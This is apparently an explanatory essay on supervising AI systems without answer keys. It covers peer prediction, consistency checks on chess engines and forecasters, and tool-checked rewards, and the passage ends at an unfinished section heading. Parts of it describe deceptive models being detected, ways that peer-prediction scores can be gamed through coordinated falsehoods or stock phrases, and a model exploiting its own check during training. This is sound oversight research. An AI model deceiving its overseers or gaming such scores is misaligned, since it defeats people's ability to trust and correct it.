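The shop also needs to know in advance how often products please people. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes this need by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. People earn points for accurate predictions, and for their own answer they receive the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. If 30% of an audience say they disliked a film and the average prediction was 20%, those who answered "disliked" receive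 ln 1.5, or 0.41, while those who answered "liked" receive −0.13.

Honest answers score better here because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who disliked the film has reason to expect more dislike than the rest of the audience does, and so expects "disliked" to be more common than people predict on average. Prelec designed the method for subjective questions like this one, which have no correct answer beyond each person's own opinion. It therefore rewards honest reports of beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. Even someone who wrongly believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania can expect to score best by saying so.

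### Answers that are more popular than expected

Most people get the capital of Pennsylvania wrong, which is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that can overturn such a majority by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

In a worked example from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The 80% who wrongly say yes expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% say no, but expect 80% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". Since "no" actually gets 20% of the votes, it is the surprisingly popular answer.

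Counting votes and asking people how confident they are can't always achieve the same result. Prelec and colleagues proved this by constructing two cases with ideally rational respondents, one modelled on Philadelphia and one on Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
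| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so no rule that uses only these could get both right. The predictions distinguish the questions, because "yes" gets fewer votes than everyone predicted for Philadelphia and more than they predicted for Columbia.

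In tests with people, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 items. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. Like majority voting, the rule can pick a false answer if people's evidence is misleading.

Language models don't seem to benefit in the same way. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 25 answers from each of five models and also asked the models to predict the vote. The rule had no consistent advantage over simpler ones. On 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the opposite of the rule's answer was correct 80% of the time. Reversing the rule gave no such benefit on the other question sets, so an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know when to reverse it.

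The models predicted the vote much better than they predicted which answers were correct. The rule needs a minority that knows the answer and expects to be outvoted, and a pool of similar models may not contain such a minority. Shuo Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* used four models to judge 871 code review items and found every version of the truth serum about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. The truth serum's confidence scores matched actual accuracy better, though, with 21–32% less calibration error.

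### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to models' written answers. In each round, one model is the source, whose answer receives a score. Another is the target, and a separate model called the expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without and then with the source's answer in its prompt. The source's score is

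S = log p(target's answer | source's answer) − log p(target's answer),

where p is the expert's probability. Every participant takes a turn as source with the others as targets, and its scores are added up.

Suppose the expert initially gives the target's answer a probability of 2%. If the source's answer raises this to 10%, the source scores ln 5, or 1.61. If another source's answer lowers it from 2% to 1%, that source scores −0.69. The expert doesn't have to judge which answer is correct. Before each estimate, it reads three earlier questions with answers from the same models, so it can learn how their answers tend to be related.

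The scores cover the whole written answer, not just the conclusion. An informed answer can therefore help predict a target answer even when the target is wrong, since someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes. Someone who made the mistake is less able to predict a correct solution. If this difference is large enough, peer prediction can favor a well-informed minority, which a majority vote can't.

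### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to every combination of answers the participants might privately hold. Under this assumption, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

The proof depends on mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. With honest reports, the expected score for a source and target with answers X and Y is

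I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Changing an answer without adding new information can't increase this quantity. For example, if two models each believe "yes" half the time and agree on 80% of questions, honest reports score 0.19 on average. If both always say "yes", an expert who knows this can predict the target perfectly without the source, so the score is 0. The theorem rules out the problem in the shop, where everyone scored higher by giving the same empty report than by being honest.

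It does not rule out every dishonest equilibrium. If both models always report the opposite of what they believe and the expert knows this, their answers still carry the same information and score 0.19. An uninformative answer can also score well before the expert has learned to expect it. If the expert gives a stock phrase a 5% probability, then raises it to 50% after seeing another model use the phrase, the phrase scores ln 10, or about 2.3. The three earlier examples should make this harder, but they help less if models coordinate on a different falsehood for each question. The proof covers only participants who alter their own private answers, not models that coordinate using other information the expert lacks.

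Peer prediction can reward a wrong answer even when every model is honest, because models can share a common misconception. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) discusses the belief that Adam and Eve ate an apple, although the Bible doesn't name the fruit. Suppose one model's answer of "apple" raises the expert's probability that another model will say "apple" from 40% to 80%. The first model scores 0.69 for an honest mistake. A model that correctly answers that the Bible doesn't name the fruit might lower that probability to 30% and score −0.29. Under the theorem's assumptions, the correct model still does best on average by reporting what it believes, but it isn't guaranteed to outscore the models that are wrong.

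Models with different training may not share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues proved a second theorem for participants and experts whose priors are independent draws from one population. With enough of them, honesty is approximately an equilibrium: with probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by deviating from it. The required number of participants, and of experts, is

(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ],

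where I₀ limits how strongly two answers can be related, L₀ limits how far priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, this requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. (The proof mentions a version with ε² in place of ε, which would require even more.) The main experiments used a handful of participants and usually one expert, so their results have to stand on their own. This weaker theorem also doesn't show that honesty pays better than other equilibria, and a large population can still share a false belief.

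### Detecting deception with a small expert

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, and models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training it to prefer answers rated highly by a judge model was less effective, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

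This is some evidence that the score can serve as a training target, but the test was fairly easy. The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so the task was mostly to pick out honest answers that were already there. The team also selected the pairs before training, so the model could not look for new ways to raise its score. Similar training hardly changed ordinary Llama models, so the result is about restoring truthfulness, not adding knowledge.

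Another experiment compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings distinguished the two less accurately than guessing would. Peer prediction distinguished them better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can predict much of the target's answer without help. A weak expert relies more on the source, so an honest source improves its predictions more and a deceptive one worsens them more.

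The pattern has exceptions. Across 36 pairings of experts and participants, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants.

Detecting deception is also easier than detecting ordinary mistakes. The table shows how scores correlated with the correctness of individual answers from four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

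| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues argue that such correlations are low because an answer is either right or wrong, while scores vary continuously. This explains little of the shortfall, since a bell-shaped score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of labelled questions, but an overseer would have to assume that the chosen expert also works on questions without labels.

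### Mathematics and general knowledge

Peer prediction scores tracked accuracy much better in some domains than in others. Qiu and colleagues had three Llama models answer questions in every domain and compared the models' average scores with their average accuracy.

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
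| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The correlation was 0.66 for STEM subjects and 0.33 for other subjects. The team concludes that the method works better for reasoning than for knowledge. They suggest that models' priors may differ less in scientific subjects, which would bring the experiments closer to the theorem's assumptions, but they did not test this.

The negative figure for general knowledge could arise even if true answers score higher than false ones on the same question. The score measures how much the source helps the expert, which is little when the expert already gives an easy answer a high probability. If that probability rises from 90% to 95%, the source scores only 0.05. Easy subjects could therefore have high accuracy and low scores. Even so, an overseer couldn't use the scores to find the general knowledge topics on which models are reliable.

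### When different models make the same mistake

Peer prediction also works less well when models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often this happens in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. One, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. The other, from Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the figures were 60% and 33%.

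Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models. The regression for Helm implies a rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Shared errors also distort a judge's ratings, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark it as correct. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

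Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that takes accuracy into account. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so the measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often the models agree and c_exp is how often they would agree if their errors were independent and evenly spread. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions. Independent models would agree on about 65% of them. If these two agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so it also reflects how confident they are.

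Among 130 models tested on two reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions accounted for little of this. In a separate test, nine judges rated free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. Judges tended to give higher ratings to models more similar to themselves. The correlation averaged 0.84 and was still 0.35–0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a large Llama model, 71% to 67%, though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

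Newer results also show strongly shared errors, although they are less direct tests of the trend with capability. In the panels of judges that Hossain and colleagues studied, errors were about three times as strongly correlated among the three leading models as in the mixed panel of eleven. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1–0.3, which suggests that unforeseeable events don't fully explain the models' correlation, but the human figures come from other research and may not be directly comparable.

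Different models can still correct one another when they make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and used the consensus of a panel of other models to choose among them. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the panel's choice was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions. The panel chose a correct solution whenever the 12 included one. These were mathematics problems, and Liu had found few unanimous errors in mathematics.

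Qiu and colleagues did not test peer prediction on honest models that share a misconception. Their closest test varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The deceptive participants had instructions to invent falsehoods, and models that invent them separately may not choose the same one. A misconception that models learned from the same training text would give an expert a more consistent pattern to predict.

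## Logical checks on chess engines, forecasts and legal judgments

Peer prediction needs several models and can fail when they share a misconception. A logical check can expose an error in a single model, because it needs only related questions and a rule that their true answers must satisfy. ICM and CCS use such rules as one part of a larger score, but a rule can also be a test by itself.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. Nobody knows the right figure, but a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so the model should put Argentina's chance of surviving it at 50% or more. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The check doesn't show which one, and both forecasts can be wrong even if they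 pass.

### Chess positions that must have equal value

Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). People can't tell whether a rating of 0.3 is correct, but the rules of chess imply that some positions have the same value. Fluri and colleagues used four checks:

- **Board transformations:** rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling changes nothing.
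- **Position mirroring:** the value stays the same if White and Black swap positions.
- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it doesn't affect the expected result.
- **Recommended moves:** playing the engine's own best move should leave its rating about the same.

| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | Ratings differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
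| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large violations were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White checkmate.

The number of violations found depends on how testers look for them. With the engine at a stronger setting, board transformations changed its rating by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of random positions. A search algorithm that looked for bad cases raised this to 0.2–0.5%. Failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6 when Leela searched eight times as many positions before rating a board. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes two further tests of Stockfish, another superhuman engine. One found deviations from every rule it tested.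 The other, which used deeper searches and positions from real games, found the engine much more consistent.

### Forecasts that break the rules of probability

Fluri and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 questions about the future. The table shows how often each model strongly violated a rule.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
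| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, which connects P(A given B) with P(B given A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex rules such as Bayes' rule may continue to expose errors as models improve. But the table exaggerates the difference between the rules. For the first two, a violation counts as strong when the gap is over 20 percentage points. The score for Bayes' rule is a square root, so a gap of just over 4 points counts as strong.

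### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it allows

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated these tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They collected questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and had a language model write others from news articles. A model then turned these into related questions, such as the opposite of one question or a combination of two. They removed combinations of unrelated questions and any questions that didn't have the intended logical relationship. The forecaster answered each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

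The team used ten rules, including these three:

- **Negation:** P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- **Conjunction:** P(A and B) can't exceed P(A) or P(B), and it can't be lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1. If A has a chance of 80% and B has 70%, the chance of both must be between 50% and 70%.
- **Conditionals:** P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). If A has a chance of 60%, and B has a chance of 50% once A has happened, the chance of both is 30%.

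To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues calculated how much a trader could gain from each violation without risk, which economists call arbitrage. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to an event and 50% to its negation, and will buy bets at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster one ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if the event happens, and another for 0.50 that pays 1 if it doesn't. The trader collects 1.20 and pays out on exactly one ticket, so they gain 0.20 whatever happens.

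This simple gain treats all ten-point gaps alike. Forecasts of 50% and 60% allow the same gain as forecasts of 89% and 1%, although a gap usually matters more near 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagined a market whose payments depend on the logarithm of the probability. If the forecaster gives p to the event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

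V is 0.057 for the 89% and 1% pair and 0.010 for the 50% and 60% pair. The team used 0.010 as the threshold for a violation. For the 70% and 50% pair, V is 0.043. The calculation also produces the consistent pair of forecasts that earns the trader this profit, about 60% and 40% in this case. These forecasts can replace the original pair.

### How consistent newer forecasters are

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, violated the negation rule on more than half of the pairs. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, whether a stock's next-day return would fall within certain ranges. They measured how much guaranteed profit per unit bet a bettor could make against each model's forecasts. The 70% and 50% pair would score 0.10 on this measure. Scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public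 weights, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so repeated sampling would have missed most of its contradictions. The contradictions almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions about a stock in one reply. An irrelevant note in the prompt, such as one from a user who knew nothing about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%, could make them about ten times larger.

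The company FutureSearch reports in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that leading AI agents rarely fail simple logical checks outright, but this may depend on the agent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%. The root-mean-square error in the total was about 22 percentage points, though a few very large misses could account for much of this.

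### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' Brier scores with their violations of each rule. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

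| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionals | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Negation was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and on the news questions forecasters that violated it more were somewhat more accurate. Part of the correlation for the other rules arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, slightly below the correlations for all ten rules. With so few forecasters, this small difference is only weak evidence that consistency adds information beyond the knowledge test.

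Newer comparisons found similar patterns. Andrews and Sarkar ranked models by consistency and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, although the models' accuracy differed little and some models may have seen the outcomes in training. FutureSearch found a correlation of 0.85 among nine agents, using a looser standard than logic. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but they imply that if Russia did invade another European country, Austria would very likely be among the targets, which is absurd. FutureSearch had a model find and correct such forecasts, then measured how much they changed. The corrections depend on which outcomes that model rates as plausible, so the score may partly measure agreement with a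 good forecaster.

All these correlations compare whole forecasters, so they can help an overseer choose between two systems, but they don't show which of the chosen system's forecasts to trust.

### Whether repairs improve accuracy

A repair can guarantee a better total score without improving the forecast someone wanted. Suppose it changes the 70% forecast for an event to 60% and the 50% forecast for its negation to 40%. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if it doesn't, the total falls from 0.74 to 0.72. But if the event happens, the forecast for it is worse, at 60% instead of 70%, and the whole gain comes from the forecast for its negation.

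This may help explain why Paleka and colleagues found that their repairs did not reliably improve accuracy. The repairs made forecasts more consistent with the rule used in the repair, but not reliably with other rules.

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair GPT-5.1's forecasts, using groups of about seven related questions. The last three rows of the table show results from a smaller model they trained to revise the forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements. Violations here are probabilities that should add up to 100% but don't.

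| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Use the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model that reads GPT-5.1's reasons | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, without a penalty for inconsistency in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| The same, without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% |

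The second row shows that perfectly consistent forecasts can be less accurate than the inconsistent ones they replace. The trained model did best. Removing the penalty for inconsistency did not significantly change its accuracy, but removing the reasons eliminated most of its gain. Contradictory forecasts may rest on different evidence, and someone who reads the reasons can judge which evidence is better. The trained model also learned from the outcomes of past events, so its improvement relied partly on labels.

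FutureSearch's corrections improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, four of them significantly. No gain exceeded 0.0031, and less consistent agents tended to gain more. The gains could come from the reviewing model's knowledge as well as from consistency.

### Consistency as a training target

A model can also learn to satisfy particular rules without becoming more accurate. Fluri and colleagues saw an early hint of this when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second model to search for rules that the first will break, so that the first can't just learn to satisfy a fixed set.

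Training on real outcomes has a mixed effect on consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 50,000 questions from news articles and 2,000 from a forecasting site. Training improved the model's arbitrage score by 75% for conjunctions but worsened it by 46% for negation. The improvement across all ten rules is 15% in the detailed results but 44% in the main text.

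*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded models for giving similar answers to reworded factual questions. Accuracy rose on TriviaQA but fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions. The reward alone wouldn't stop a model from giving every question the same reply, but these models could also use retrieved documents, which may have kept their answers close to the facts.

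*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains models to judge a scenario against a set of rules. The reward compares each new judgment with the verdicts the model gave on each rule separately before training. Because those verdicts are fixed, the model can't increase its reward by changing them, but if they are wrong, it may learn to repeat their errors.

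### Legal rulings

Lawyers may disagree about the right ruling in a case but still agree on how rulings in related cases should compare. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made some of the suspects' criminal records worse and others better. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail at first but approved it after the record was made worse.

They also trained a small language model to predict whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact it gave the most weight changed half of its "no violation" decisions and 7% of its "violation" decisions. As in chess, a targeted search found far more failures than random tests.

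Newer models can still be sensitive to wording. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reworded questions about 30 human rights cases and found that 13.8–23.3% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. In a test on contracts, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that one model gave the same answer throughout on 24 of 30 items but was wrong on three of those, and another did so on 25 but was wrong on four.

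### Why more links make a stronger test

Suppose a model compares the rainfall of every pair of cities in a list. Its answers are consistent if they put the cities in a single order.

| Cities | Comparisons | Possible sets of answers | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | 35 trillion | 3.6 million |

With two cities, either answer passes the consistency check. When a model compares every pair among ten cities, each answer has to fit with many others, so random guesses pass only about once in ten million attempts. But a model that orders the cities alphabetically always passes. Comparing more cities therefore helps expose scattered errors, but not errors that follow the same pattern across questions.

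Andrews and Sarkar tested the effect of links directly by giving GPT-OSS-120B sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were connected. In the more connected sets, the chances of four combined events (two in the two-day version) had to add up to the chance of a single event. The guaranteed profit per unit bet was higher in these sets, by about 0.001 for questions about two stocks and about 0.002 for questions about two days. These differences are small in absolute terms, but the model's score on the basic test was only 0.002.

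Chess has an unusually complete set of logical links between the values of its positions. A position is winning if some move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and every line of play eventually ends in a checkmate or a draw, whose value is set by the rules. An engine that rated every position 0 would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks, but its rating of checkmate would be wrong. If an engine rated every finished game correctly and followed the rule about moves at every earlier position, all its ratings would be right. There are far too many positions to check them all, so a real test can only check a sample.

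Forecasts also have many logical links to each other, but none leads to a known answer until some of the events have happened. A forecaster who gives 50% to every simple question and its negation passes the negation check. If they also give 50% to every combination, they fail the check on conditionals, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second given the first make a 25% chance of both. But they could treat the simple events as independent coin tosses, calculate every other probability from that, and satisfy all ten rules without knowing anything about the world. Andrews and Sarkar point out that even someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

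An isolated fact, such as the date of a minor treaty, has few links of either kind, so a model can repeat a wrong date without contradicting itself. Checking the date against the signers' lifetimes would catch only a large error. Paleka and colleagues cite an experiment by Raj and colleagues that used TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions and found little or no correlation between the accuracy of answers and their consistency when questions were reworded.

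Value judgments can be checked against one another even when no correct answers are known. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reworded ten moral scenarios and found that models from five families gave the same verdict on at least nine. A stronger test would look for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalizing models for choices that no single set of preferences could explain. He warns that a model could pass every such test and still have terrible preferences.

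People may also dispute the links themselves. Two moral cases should receive the same verdict only if they don't differ in any way that matters, and people often disagree about whether a difference matters.

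## Tasks that people cannot grade: checkable results, easier training tasks and open-ended research

An overseer can compare a forecast with what later happens, and a rating of a chess position with how the game ends. Many tasks beyond human ability have no such outcome, but there may be a partial substitute for an answer key. A program can test the results of some tasks, and for others people can correctly label easier related tasks. Open-ended research often allows neither, so assessing it depends largely on human judgment.

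### Hard to find, easy to check

In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 4, 6, 7 and 25, each used once, and the target is 99, one solution is 25 × 4 − (7 − 6). There are 7,680 ways to order four numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, but checking one of them takes only three calculations. With six numbers, there are about 31 million ways, and checking one takes five calculations.

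Many tasks share this asymmetry. Running a program against tests is usually much easier than writing it, and a computer can test a proposed integral by evaluating it at sample points. He and his colleagues argue that such checks suit training because they stay reliable as the model improves. A compiler, for example, is unaffected by updates to the model, whereas the agreement among the model's own answers changes with every update.

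They tested a version of this idea on two Qwen3 base models with 4,000 Countdown puzzles. Each model wrote solutions, then judged them right or wrong under a separate prompt, and those verdicts served as the reward. Both models became more accurate than versions rewarded for confidence. Around update 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model tried to exploit the check, but they recovered and stayed above 50% accuracy while the share of correct solutions kept rising. A model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from over 60% to over 80%.

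This is more encouraging than the rise and fall seen with majority voting, but the model was still grading itself. Self-grading has an advantage over majority voting because the model can check each answer by redoing a sum, and the result of the sum doesn't depend on how often the model gives that answer. The wording of the check also mattered, since the smaller base model improved with only one of the two checking prompts. An overseer without labels might not have known which one to use.

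### Votes checked by running code

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used evidence from outside the model. Like TTRL, their method starts with 64 solutions to each problem. A second language model turns the calculations in each solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the output matches the solution's final answer, that solution gets several votes instead of one (five in the most successful setting).

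Suppose 30 solutions end in 197 and 12 end in 204, and two of the 197 solutions and nine of the 204 solutions pass the check. Ordinary voting would choose 197. With the extra votes, 197 gets 38 and 204 gets 48, so 204 becomes the pseudo-label. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct after training with ordinary voting and with tool-checked voting.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
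|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

Tool-checked voting did better in all 15 comparisons. This consistency is more convincing than most of the individual gains, many of which are no larger than the variation between runs.

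The computer does the arithmetic correctly, but the model that writes the program can copy a mistake from the solution, and the program then confirms the wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the check passed about half of the right solutions, and only a quarter of the solutions it passed were right. Together with the check's overall accuracy of 73%, these figures imply that about 13% of all the solutions were right, so passing the check roughly doubled a solution's chance of being right. The check is therefore accurate enough to improve voting, but too unreliable to replace it. Giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding every solution that failed, and a very weak checking model made the labels less stable than ordinary voting did.

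Running code accounted for only half of the largest gain. Training with a checking model that ran no code raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running code raised it to 20.8%. The score reached only 16.7% when the model being trained wrote the checking programs for its own solutions. However, the larger Llama model and Qwen3-4B did almost as well when they checked their own solutions as when a separate model checked them.

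The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, A says that B is a knave, and B says that they are of different types. A model translated each puzzle into logical formulas for a solver. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training with ordinary voting and 78.5% after training with tool-checked voting. The solver can work out from the two statements alone that A is the knave, so in these puzzles the tool comes close to supplying the answer key.

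Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such rewards, that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. The two experiments by Liao and colleagues fit this pattern, since the tool helped more where it could settle the whole question.

### Proofs that a program can check

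Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, not an object that a program can easily test. With a proof checker such as Lean, a proof that took years to find may take seconds to check. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

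In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that the fastest possible methods for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers take about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. The standard method takes about n³, and one that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes about n^2.81. Many researchers had expected the limit to be n².

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the manuscript has 111 pages but the statement that Lean checks is short and readable. The statement lists the operations a method may use, counts one unit for each, requires the output to equal the matrix product, and states that the smallest achievable exponent is 9/4. An overseer can therefore accept the result without following the proof.

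Experts already rely on formal proof checking in systems such as Lean. When OpenAI's model extended a result by the computer scientist Henry Yuen, he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean formalization, but that he would need time to digest it. Proofs that haven't been formalized are riskier. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

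### Whether the formal statement is the right one

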